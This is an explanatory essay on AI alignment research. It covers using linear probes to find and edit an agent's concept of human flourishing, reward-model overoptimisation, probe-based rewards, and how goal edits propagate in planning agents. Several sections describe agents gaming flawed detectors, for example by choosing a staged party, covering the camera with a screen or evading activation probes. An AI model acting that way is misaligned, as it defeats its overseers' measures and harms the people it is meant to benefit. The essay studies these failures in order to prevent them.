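1. The designers evoke the concept and record what happens. For example, they show the agent thousands of video clips, save the activations during each clip, and label the clip 1 if it shows people flourishing and 0 if it doesn't.
2. They fit a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations, and test it on clips they held back.
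3. They intervene. They change the activations in the direction that the probe has found and see whether the agent's predictions change as they should.

The probe computes

p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

where z₁ is the activation of the first unit, w₁ is its weight, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights and b until p is close to the label on most clips. The designers keep the formula simple on purpose. A powerful probe might learn to recognise flourishing by itself from raw information about the scene, and then its success would reveal little about the agent's own concepts.

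Taken together, the weights w define a direction in the space of activations. To intervene, the designers replace the activations z with

z′ = z + α · w/‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and α sets the size of the push. Suppose the agent is predicting what a town will be like next year. After a push towards flourishing, it should predict healthier people and livelier streets. If it predicts a presenter saying "human flourishing" instead, the designers have found the wrong concept. If its predictions hardly change, the probe may be reading information that the model stores but doesn't use.

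### Flourishing, or somebody talking about it

Byrnes's plan involves recording which units become active when a character in a video says "human flourishing". He acknowledged that the plan could fail because those units might represent a person saying the words, or a person saying the words in a video, rather than human flourishing itself.

An invented example with two units shows how the mistake happens. Unit 1 is active when the people on screen are thriving, and unit 2 is active when someone says the words "human flourishing". Every training clip either shows a thriving town while a narrator praises human flourishing, or contains neither. A probe with weights of 3 and 3 and b = −3 gets all these clips right. With the same b, weights of 6 and 0 would do just as well, and so would weights of 0 and 6, which detect only the words. To separate the two concepts, the designers need clips in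 which only one of them is present.

| Clip | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Correct label | Probe with weights 3, 3 | Probe with weights 6, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator praises human flourishing over a thriving town | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Empty car park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Silent film of a thriving town | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Speech about human flourishing in a burning city | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

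Once the last two clips are in the training data, only a probe that relies on unit 1 fits all four.

Unit 1 could still be a lookalike, for instance if it responds to smiles. In the comments on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI*, the reader who raised the paper moon argues that someone who can't tell a genuine smile from a pained one can in practice only care about the upward curve of the lips. The designers could add clips of people smiling through pain and of contented people with straight faces. This works only if the agent has already learned the difference. If it hasn't, its world model contains no better concept to find, and the agent needs more experience before anyone edits it.

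Extra clips only rule out lookalikes that someone has thought of, so Byrnes would also study when else the candidate units activate and what they connect to.

Byrnes considers it especially important that the agent not confuse flourishing people with videos of flourishing people. Every clip is a video, so the two occur together throughout the data. An agent that didn't separate them might value a film studio as much as a hospital. Byrnes wants the agent to learn that the real world is real and that videos aren't, and he suspects this will take some training with a robot body. That could put a developer at a commercial disadvantage if its rivals skip it. The designers could test whether the agent has learned the difference by placing a person in front of the robot and showing the same person on a screen. An agent that understands screens should predict that it can hand a cup only to the person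 in front of it.

### Why Byrnes wants a single chunk

Byrnes's plan requires a single stored concept, which he calls a chunk. A chunk may be spread over thousands of units, as long as they work together as one concept. A composite thought, by contrast, exists only while the agent is assembling it from other concepts.

Suppose the designers want an agent with the additive critic described earlier to value "people control machines", but its world model has no single concept for that. If they give a value of 10 to each of the pieces "people", "control" and "machines", the thought "machines control people" gets the same score because it has the same pieces. If the world model does have a single concept for human control, that concept should be active in "people control machines" and inactive in "machines control people", so the critic can score them differently.

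A composite is also harder to record, because the agent may attend to a different part of it at each moment. Byrnes suspects that the more complicated a sentence is, and the harder it is to find vivid examples of it, the harder it will be to make an AGI want what the sentence describes.

A probe can't establish that a concept is a chunk, because it adds up many activations. It could score well by combining separate concepts of health, wealth and laughter. The designers would have to look for cases where some of these are present without the others, such as a poor but happy village, and see whether the pattern responds as a whole.

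### Daytime, honesty and copied minds

All this assumes that the agent has a concept with roughly the same boundaries as the human one. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners arrive at much the same concepts, is a reason to expect this.

In the post where he first sketched his plan, Byrnes took Wentworth to be starting from a three-dimensional world of separate objects, hoping to define those objects precisely and then prove theorems about what an AGI wants. Byrnes doubted that this would get far, because much of what people care about, such as honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell, or daytime, isn't an object in a place.

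Wentworth replied that his abstractions don't have to be located anywhere. They are natural because many parts of the world carry the same information. If he measures bright light outside his house, he can be confident that it is bright outside his office too. Measurements all over the area rise and fall together, and "daytime" is the hidden variable that summarises what they share. A person or machine that has to learn to predict light levels will do better with such a variable.

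His reply covered daytime but not honesty, a concept much closer to what designers would need. An honest person's statements also correlate with many other things, such as her memories, her other statements and the facts. But a careful liar produces nearly the same correlations until someone catches him, so a learner could easily form a concept of "hasn't been caught lying" instead.

Byrnes then asked about concepts that an AI finds useful but people don't have. Wentworth agreed that some would exist, but expected that people could understand them. A person who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow, but can learn it by seeing some.

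Byrnes's next example was an em, a human mind copied into a computer. Suppose he had never heard of ems and someone asked his permission to make them. To decide whether he cared about their well-being, he would try out analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts triggered his innate feelings of care. An AGI could do the same if it had humanlike drives, but building those drives would already solve most of the alignment problem.

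Wentworth thought the AI would only have to model human reasoning well enough to work out how people would value an em. He thought it shouldn't copy that reasoning for everything else, because people make serious mistakes. His example was an inventor who designs a cheap fusion generator without considering whether it could be turned into a bomb. Byrnes answered that a model good enough to predict people's values would amount to a humanlike AGI called a "subroutine". He argued that the AI around it would be redundant if the subroutine was trustworthy, and might not notice if it wasn't.

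Byrnes added a note to his post that Wentworth disagreed with his description, called his own scepticism mild, and said Wentworth might talk him out of it. Wentworth granted that deciding what to value may use largely the same mental activities as any other thinking. He still expected, though only weakly, that the source of human values would be separable from the rest of human reasoning.

The dispute about ems is mostly about how a concept should apply to something new, which a correct probe wouldn't settle. The dispute about daytime directly affects the search for a concept, because if useful concepts summarize widely shared information, designers have good reason to expect an agent to have a concept of daytime and some reason to expect it to have a concept of flourishing.

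Another reader proposed avoiding the search by forcing the AI to describe the world as objects in three-dimensional space, in a format the programmers had chosen. The AI would then represent a photograph of a happy person as a flat object and couldn't mistake it for a person. But by the reader's own account, such an AI probably wouldn't count an em as a person unless the programmers told it to, and people may be unable to define honesty precisely.

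Byrnes has also considered matching the agent's world model against a human-readable reference model, such as Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge. He expects the match to be fuzzy, with each model lacking some concepts that the other has. He has a little hope for this approach because computers can learn to translate between two languages without any translated examples, by matching the languages' structures. Two world models might be matched in the same way.

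### Human concepts in a chess program

Experiments on existing systems can show whether networks learn humanlike concepts and whether probes find them, but the results are only indirect evidence about Byrnes's plan.

AlphaZero is a useful early case because it taught itself chess without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its network for concepts that people use. They took some from the scoring function of the chess program Stockfish and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops. They fitted sparse linear probes, which use only a small share of each layer's 16,384 activations, on positions from 100,000 human games.

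For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each probe with

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction, and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. As controls, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

Many human concepts could be read from the network's activations, often more accurately than from the board. After ten layers, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. The network developed its concepts in much the same way in a second training run. These results are encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, though both runs used the same design and the rules of chess leave less room for different concepts than the real world does.

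Some concepts were hard or impossible to read, especially ones about pawns, perhaps because the probes could use so few activations. Others, such as the difference in the number of pieces, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later layers. So designers who recorded only the last layer could miss a concept that the network had used earlier.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors. In all twelve where it overrated White's position, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. The probe had apparently learned to respond partly to a lookalike of the score, the chance of winning a queen. That chance usually goes with a good score, but not when the opponent is about to take a queen back.

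A probe can't distinguish a concept from something that always accompanies it, and interventions have problems too. In chess, for example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, nobody can change the board to let the queen move freely without also changing other facts about the position. Researchers can instead alter the network's activations directly, but this may put the network into a state that never occurs in play and make its later computations meaningless.

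### Concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, which is the case Byrnes put to Wentworth. They had no human labels for such concepts, so they used AlphaZero's own choices. For each position they compared the line of play that its search preferred with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

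v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the rejected line. The vector represents something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of.

Next they kept only the candidate concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because these fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's own games.

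Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. One concept involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's pawns, which in one line allowed a queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage. A grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards. On another concept, which favoured space over material, a player chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it afterwards.

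These results fit Wentworth's comparison with snow, since people learned concepts that were new to them. But each player saw only four puzzles per concept at each stage, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The filters selected concepts that a student network could learn, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn.

Schut and colleagues also intervened on AlphaZero's activations, using ordinary strategic themes that people had labelled. When they pushed the activations towards a theme while AlphaZero tried 100 puzzles on that theme, it found more of the right moves. Vectors that were better at recognising their theme in new positions helped more. Byrnes's designers would want to see this kind of specific effect, because the push changed behaviour in the way the concept's meaning implies.

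### Probing learned world models

AlphaZero is given the rules of chess, but Byrnes's agent would have to learn from experience what its actions will do. Recent work on learned world models is therefore closer to his case, though still far from AGI.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that had learned to predict the screen in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes read the ball's horizontal position with an r² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. Linear probes on raw pixels failed, with an r² of −1.31, so the models had put the ball's position into a form that a linear probe could read. The probes also read the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but so did probes on raw pixels, so those results are weak evidence of what the models learned.

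Zhang then shifted the activations in IRIS along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a larger shift in almost any direction should change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only the size of the change in the predictions, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the shift should have put it.

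A correct probe does not show that the agent can plan with the concept. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares versions of a world model on a task where a robot must push a T-shaped block into place. Linear probes read the state of the scene about equally well in the four versions that worked (r² of 0.89 or 0.90), but planning succeeded 49% of the time with the worst version and 93% with the best.

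Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested more directly whether models predict the effects of actions on a quantity they represent. One test used a simulated running robot called Cheetah and three copies of LeWorldModel, which learns from video without reward. Vakalis first confirmed that a probe could read the robot's current speed, with an r² of about 0.6. Vakalis then gave the simulator and the model the same actions and compared the effects on speed five steps later. The model's predictions had an r² between −6.33 and −3.36, which is worse than predicting that the actions had no effect.

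The error was hard to see from outside because the model's activations changed, overall, in nearly the right direction. But the part of the change that carried information about speed was almost at right angles to the true effect and about twice as large as it should have been. An agent with this fault could have a perfectly readable concept of flourishing but badly misjudge which plans would bring it about. If designers gave that concept a high value, the agent would pursue the wrong plans.

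The failure wasn't always this extreme. Five copies of another model, PreJEPA, mostly predicted effects that were too small, and on a second task only one of three copies of LeWorldModel failed as badly. All of them still did worse than a probe that read the real outcome. The tests covered two simple tasks over five steps, and Vakalis didn't test whether the errors made any plans worse.

Vakalis also probed six places in DreamerV3, a well-known agent that learns by imagining what will happen. The agent represents the present as a set of probabilities and draws a sample from them to continue its imagined future. Only the probabilities carried the relevant quantity at all four stages of training, so designers could find a concept in the probabilities while the agent imagines with a sample that may lack it.

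The other result came from three copies of TD-MPC2, which resembles Byrnes's design more than most agents do because it plans with a learned world model and a critic. Probes could read the relevant quantity in situations that a trained agent normally gets into, but not in situations produced by random actions. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) compared TD-MPC2's internal states with a simulated pendulum and also found that the result depended on conditions. The two matched only for some settings and prediction lengths, though the method might have missed a nonlinear match. A concept detector that works in familiar situations therefore needs separate tests in unfamiliar ones, because a powerful agent's plans may lead there.

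### Byrnes's doubts about interpretability

In his 2026 revision of the series, Byrnes cautions people against relying on interpretability to make brain-like AGI safe. He gives four reasons.

- People might be able to understand any one entry in the world model if they had enough time, but they might not. A charismatic salesperson uses thousands of rules of thumb that nobody could easily describe.
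- Even if people can understand one entry by careful study, there would be millions.
- The agent would keep learning, so the entries and the agent's desires would keep changing.
- If its developers kept pausing it to look again, a less careful company would let its own AGI run at full speed and overtake them.

Some people are more hopeful because they expect a brain-like agent's separate world model to be easier to read than a language model. One possible reason is that designers would know which part predicts and which part assigns value, whereas a language model's knowledge and habits are mixed together in the same weights. Byrnes regards the comparison as a distraction, since the four problems need answers whichever kind of system is worse.

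His second doubt has less force against his own plan than against a plan to audit everything an agent knows, because designers who want to give one concept a high value only have to understand that concept and its closest lookalikes. They can ignore the salesperson's tricks. The third and fourth doubts apply fully. The designers record a pattern at one moment, and if the world model keeps learning, the same pattern may mean something slightly different a year later.

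Byrnes has suggested a partial answer to the problem of pausing. Developers could add 30,000 extra thought assessors to the agent, one for each word in a dictionary, and train them on labelled videos. Their outputs wouldn't affect the agent's decisions, but would give developers a rough running account of what it was thinking about. He thinks even ten million assessors might add only 1% to the agent's computation, though this is a guess. Like other learned detectors, each assessor could respond to a lookalike, and the agent might have to revisit the labelled videos occasionally to keep the assessors up to date with its changing world model.

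### An experiment that could settle the matter

Existing studies mostly concern quantities such as a ball's position or a robot's speed, whose true values researchers can look up. They can't look up whether a real person is flourishing, but they could look up a simple version of flourishing in a simulated town. The simulator would record each resident's health, hunger and friendships, so researchers would know who was doing well without relying on what the residents said or how they looked.

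Researchers would train several model-based agents of different designs in the town, fit a probe for residents' well-being on ordinary scenes, and then freeze it. A separate team would invent the test scenes without telling the people who fitted the probe. The scenes might include banners praising the town, residents who are paid to smile, and screens that show some other, happier place. Pushing an agent's activations along the probe's direction should change its predictions about the residents but not about the banners, and pushes of the same size in random directions shouldn't have this effect. The agents would also have to predict correctly which actions make residents better off.

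If nearly all the agents passed, Byrnes's second step would look much more feasible, although a toy town is far simpler than the world an AGI would face. If the probes kept failing on lookalikes absent from the training scenes, designers would have little reason to trust a detector for flourishing. Unclear cases, such as a resident who is hungry but content, would separately test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that agents of different designs will mostly classify these residents the same way.

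The researchers would then let the agents keep learning and repeat the tests with the same frozen probes. If the probes passed at first but failed later, that would mean designers can find the concept but have to keep finding it as the agents learn, as Byrnes's third and fourth doubts describe.

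## What happens when a learned concept detector supplies the reward

In one version of Byrnes's plan, the designers find the agent's concept of human flourishing, build a detector for it, and use the detector's output as the agent's reward. Even if the detector is right about nearly every thought they test, it can be wrong about the plans the agent carries out. The designers test it on thoughts the agent usually has, but the agent acts on the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highest either because it is very good for people or because the detector badly overrates it.

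This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

### One staged party in a thousand plans

An agent is looking for ways to improve life in a town. Its planner proposes four kinds of plan, and a detector scores each one from 0 to 10. These scores are invented.

| Plan | Share of proposals | Detector's score | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
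| Mend the playground | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| Add a bus route | 30% | 5 | 5 |
| Open a clinic | 19.9% | 7 | 7 |
| Pay actors to hold an endless street party | 0.1% | 9 | 0 |

The detector is exactly right about 999 of every 1,000 proposals, but it overrates the staged party because music, crowds and smiles usually went with flourishing in its training data.

If the agent considers n proposals drawn at random, the chance that at least one of them is the party is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Whenever the party is among them, the agent chooses it because it scores highest.

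| Proposals considered | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the party | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Average detector score | 4.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Average true benefit | 4.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

Considering more proposals helps at first because the agent finds the clinic more often. The average true benefit peaks at about 20 proposals and then falls towards 0, but the detector's score keeps rising, so an engineer who watched only the score would think the agent was getting better. Testing the detector on 1,000 random proposals might also miss the problem, since there is a 37% chance that none of them would be the party.

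In Byrnes's account, a brain-like agent considers one thought at a time and may compare only a few plans before acting. This makes it less safe than it might seem, because high valence also trains the Thought Generator to propose similar thoughts more often. If the party wins once and its share of proposals grows to 10%, the agent has a 65% chance of choosing it after considering ten plans. So even if each decision is quick, the agent searches for high-valence plans over the whole course of its learning.

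### The same curve in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. RLHF often relies on a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to predict which answers they will prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large, 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and tracked the large one's score.

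They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far either method had moved the language model from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-n it is

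KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the true score relative to the starting model followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality under best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall to zero at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimising against them reduced quality less.

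Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, so higher-scoring answers still tend to be better. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. The staged party is an example of the same kind of error.

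### More labels, fewer gains

Developers can also train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so designers who fix one known lookalike of flourishing can't assume that the detector is safe to optimise against.

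Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much extra labelled data helps. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For each small model, the researchers found the best true score that it reached with any n up to 8,192. They propose that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

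√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. Once K is larger than about log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and may do harm. More labels raise the limit, but slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises it by only about 41%.

With error-free labels, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best scores. For the smallest model, a formula that used log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Both formulas fit far better than one in which gains grew in proportion to the number of labels.

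A concept learned from prediction may not escape this limit, though Herd might hope it would generalise well enough to do so. The theory behind the formula is too pessimistic for a good concept, because it assumes that labels reveal nothing about unlabelled answers. But the small models in the experiment were pretrained language models with plenty of concepts of their own, and their gains still grew slowly.

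Designers could limit the agent's search, but this would also make the agent less capable. They could also keep collecting labels. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining the reward model k times during reinforcement learning would add βd log k to the final true score. Byrnes's version of the proposal would lose this benefit because it freezes the detector before deployment. Another option is to combine several detectors and trust a plan only if they all rate it highly. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier work found that such combinations can reduce the damage. Combining detectors would do little about the staged party, however, if they had all learned from the same cheerful videos.

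### Rewards from a model's own activations

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, as a reward to reduce the number of false claims it made. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and the researchers trained Gemma to score well. The reward also depended on whether the text was readable and on topic, so that Gemma couldn't get a high reward by writing nonsense.

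The full system was 58% less likely than the original model to make false claims. It wrote up to 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose one. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims by itself after training. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text while Gemma was still writing, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves.

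Prasad and colleagues also checked whether Gemma was exploiting flaws in the reward. It still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it hadn't just learned to say less. In a separate test on the original model, choosing among more corrections kept improving the results up to 256, the largest number they tried. At that point the probes beat Gemma's own written ratings of its corrections by nearly 15 percentage points. This is encouraging for Byrnes and Herd, because the model's activations were a better guide to the quality of a correction than its written ratings.

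A search of 256 corrections is still fairly small. It would often find a flaw that affects one candidate in 1,000, but would find a flaw that affects one in 100,000 only about 0.3% of the time. Gemini also graded the final results, so if it made the same mistake during training and testing, a bad correction could count as a success. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand to guard against this.

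Training a model against a detector that reads its activations can also change those activations until the detector no longer measures what it used to. Prasad and colleagues avoided this during training by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. They found that making good corrections was easier for Gemma to learn than evading the probes, but they think more training could change this. A frozen copy would be less useful for Byrnes's agent, because the agent's plans are patterns of activation rather than text, and a copy made a year earlier might lack the concepts those plans contain.

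Other methods make the reward easier to inspect. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that splits activations into features, each meant to represent one thing, and gives each feature a weight. Designers could lower the weight of a feature for crowds and music, but only if they noticed that it was raising the score of the staged party. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions several more ways of taking rewards from a language model's internal states, including SWIFT, which uses them to choose among answers.

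### Giving a world model its goal in words

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Byrnes's design than these language models, none of which plans with a separate world model. Its agents learned a world model from images of simulated robots, without rewards or written descriptions. The researchers then linked the world model to a video-language model, a network trained to match videos with text.

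A user specifies a task in words, such as asking a robot to run.

1. The video-language model turns the words into a list of numbers.
2. A second network converts the list into a short sequence of states in the world model, which serves as the target.
3. An actor and a critic train entirely in imagined experience. Their reward is the similarity between the states the agent imagines reaching and the target states.

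Mazzaglia and colleagues tested agents on 35 tasks, using four kinds of walking or running robot and a robot arm in a kitchen. On 14 tasks whose behaviour was present in the training data, the agents averaged 0.80 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 1. A similar agent that translated in the opposite direction, from world-model states to the video-language model, averaged 0.70.

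The weaker results show how a learned concept can be slightly wrong. The humanlike robot scored only 0.35 at running. In the kitchen, the agents scored 0.62 on the burner task, compared with 0.78 for the similar agent. Mazzaglia and colleagues explain that the target sequences often included a little motion even when the task called for a still scene. An agent that matched such a target perfectly would therefore perform the task slightly wrong.

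The world model can also render its target states as images, so designers can check how the system interpreted a prompt before training the agent. Byrnes's designers would benefit from a similar check, although a few frames can show a robot standing up much better than they can show a flourishing society. The scores also cover only finished agents, so they don't show whether true performance rose and then fell as training increased the similarity.

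### Rewards from a sentence and a picture

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, had already trained a simulated humanoid robot from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They used CLIP, which turns images and text into vectors and gives similar vectors to images and captions that belong together. The reward was the cosine similarity between the sentence's vector t and the vector v of a picture of the robot:

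R = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

This is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The robot had no world model for planning, so the experiment tests the detector more than the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind.

One of the researchers judged 100 attempts at each of eight tasks, counting an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at five tasks, including kneeling and doing the splits. It managed hands on hips in 64% of attempts and failed every attempt at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may have been physically impossible because the robot had round feet.

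How often the robot knelt depended on the simulator's colours and camera angle. With the original settings, it knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. CLIP had learned from ordinary pictures, so it was less reliable on images that looked artificial. A planner that could change its surroundings might find it easier to raise its reward by changing how the scene looked than by doing the task.

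Rocamonde and colleagues also compared CLIP models of four sizes. Larger models were steadily better at separating pictures of kneeling from other pictures, but the robot learned to kneel only with rewards from the largest. With the other three, its success rate was 0%. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) likewise found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents. Larger detectors seem to help, but a detector's accuracy on a fixed set of pictures is a poor guide to what happens when an agent optimises against it. Rocamonde and colleagues left for future work how well their rewards withstand strong optimisation.

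### Does the agent have to want to fool the detector?

Byrnes's argument that the agent wouldn't choose to deceive itself also seems to apply to deliberate tampering with its concept. If the agent understands that actors are only pretending to be happy, a plan to use actors to trigger its concept shouldn't appeal to it.

But Byrnes's argument doesn't cover honest errors, where an agent chooses an overrated plan without wanting to fool anything. In the town example, the agent looks for a way to help people and finds a plan that it wrongly thinks is excellent. Gao and colleagues thought that their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose, but true quality still fell.

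How much it covers depends on which version of his plan the designers use. If a frozen detector supplies the reward, the agent may know that the party is staged, but this helps only if that knowledge reaches the detector.

If the designers edit the concept's value instead, the agent's world model has a better chance of correcting the mistake, as it did with the plan to demolish the hospital. This protects people only from mistakes that the agent can recognise using its own concept. If the concept itself is wrong about an unusual plan, the agent would see nothing to correct. Byrnes accepts that the things a concept associates may no longer occur together in unfamiliar situations, and he can only hope that the agent then settles on something good.

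A careful agent could also check its best plans before acting, to avoid harming people by mistake. Suppose its checks catch nine out of ten proposals for the staged party. The share that gets through falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so the agent can search about ten times as many proposals at the same risk. But the danger returns if the search keeps growing faster than the checks improve. With 10,000 proposals, the chance of choosing the party is 63% even with these checks.

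### Telling honest error from tampering

An experiment could measure this in the simulated town from the previous section, where researchers know how each resident is doing. They would train two groups of model-based agents. A frozen detector would supply the reward in one group, and in the other the researchers would edit the critic to value the agent's own concept of well-being. They would then have both groups search among 10 plans, then 100, then 1,000, and so on up to 100,000, and compare the score of each chosen plan with what happened to the residents.

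Before the agent carried out each plan, the researchers would use separate probes to read what the world model predicted for the residents' health, food and friendships. The probes would not affect the agent's choices. If the world model predicted hungry, lonely residents and the agent went ahead anyway, the detector or the concept would be at fault. If the world model predicted healthy residents who then fell ill, the agent would have been mistaken about the plan's consequences. A planner can also select for this second kind of mistake, because a plan will score highly if the world model exaggerates its benefits.

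The town should include an easy way to tamper with the agent's view of it, such as a screen showing happy people that fits over the agent's camera. If Byrnes is right, agents with an edited critic should leave the screen alone. If they do so but still choose the staged party more often as their search grows, they are misjudging the party rather than trying to fool their concept. If true well-being starts to fall at about the same search size in both groups, valuing the concept directly offers little protection against those errors.

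## Whether an agent's planning follows when its goal is changed

Suppose the designers find the right concept and give it a high value. The agent learned everything else under its old goal, including which plans to suggest and which facts about the world to track. If none of that changes, an agent that now values human flourishing might carry on much as before, or try to help people and do it badly.

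### One edit in three agents

The robot with two rooms can illustrate where an old goal survives. It gets a reward of 10 for plugging in at the workshop and 4 at the storeroom, so it has learned to go left to the workshop. Its owners now need the workshop for other things, so they set the critic's value for the workshop to 0.

If the robot works like DreamerV3, it goes left again. Its actor alone chooses each move. The critic is used only during training, when the actor is trained on sequences that the world model generates, so the edit can change the robot's behaviour only after more of this training.

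But more practice could also undo the edit. Dreamer learns to predict rewards as well as events, and its reward predictor still predicts a reward of 10 for plugging in at the workshop. The critic learns from these predictions, so with a learning rate of 0.5, one imagined visit raises the workshop's value from 0 to 5, and a second raises it to 7.5. The owners therefore have to correct the reward predictor too. After that, the actor can relearn without the robot moving. If the actor starts by choosing left 99% of the time, 1,000 imagined trips will include about ten to the storeroom, and each of those makes the actor a little more likely to choose the right door.

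MuZero, a Google DeepMind agent that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, searches before each move, so an edited value can affect its next move. It simulates many sequences of moves, adds up the rewards it predicts along each one, and uses the critic only to estimate what comes after the last move. If the robot's search ends when it rolls into the workshop, the plan scores −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, and the storeroom looks better. If the search also includes plugging in, the plan scores −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, because the edit didn't change the reward predictor. So an edit to the critic alone can stop working when the agent searches one step further ahead.

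Suppose the owners have corrected the predicted rewards as well. The search still relies on a learned policy for suggestions. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the rule that decides which move the search tries next. It is the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the search's current estimate of the move's value, P(a) is the probability that the learned policy gives the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. The second term favours moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has seldom tried.

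Suppose the left door is now worth 0.2 and the right door 0.8, but the policy, which learned under the old goal, still gives left 99%. If an untried move starts with a Q of 0, the search tries left 422 times before it first tries right. Right then gets a much higher Q, so the search tries only right from then on. But MuZero favours the move it has tried most often, so after 800 tries it still favours left, by 422 to 378. It needs about 845 tries in total before right has more tries than left. If the policy gave each door 50%, the search would try right on its second attempt.

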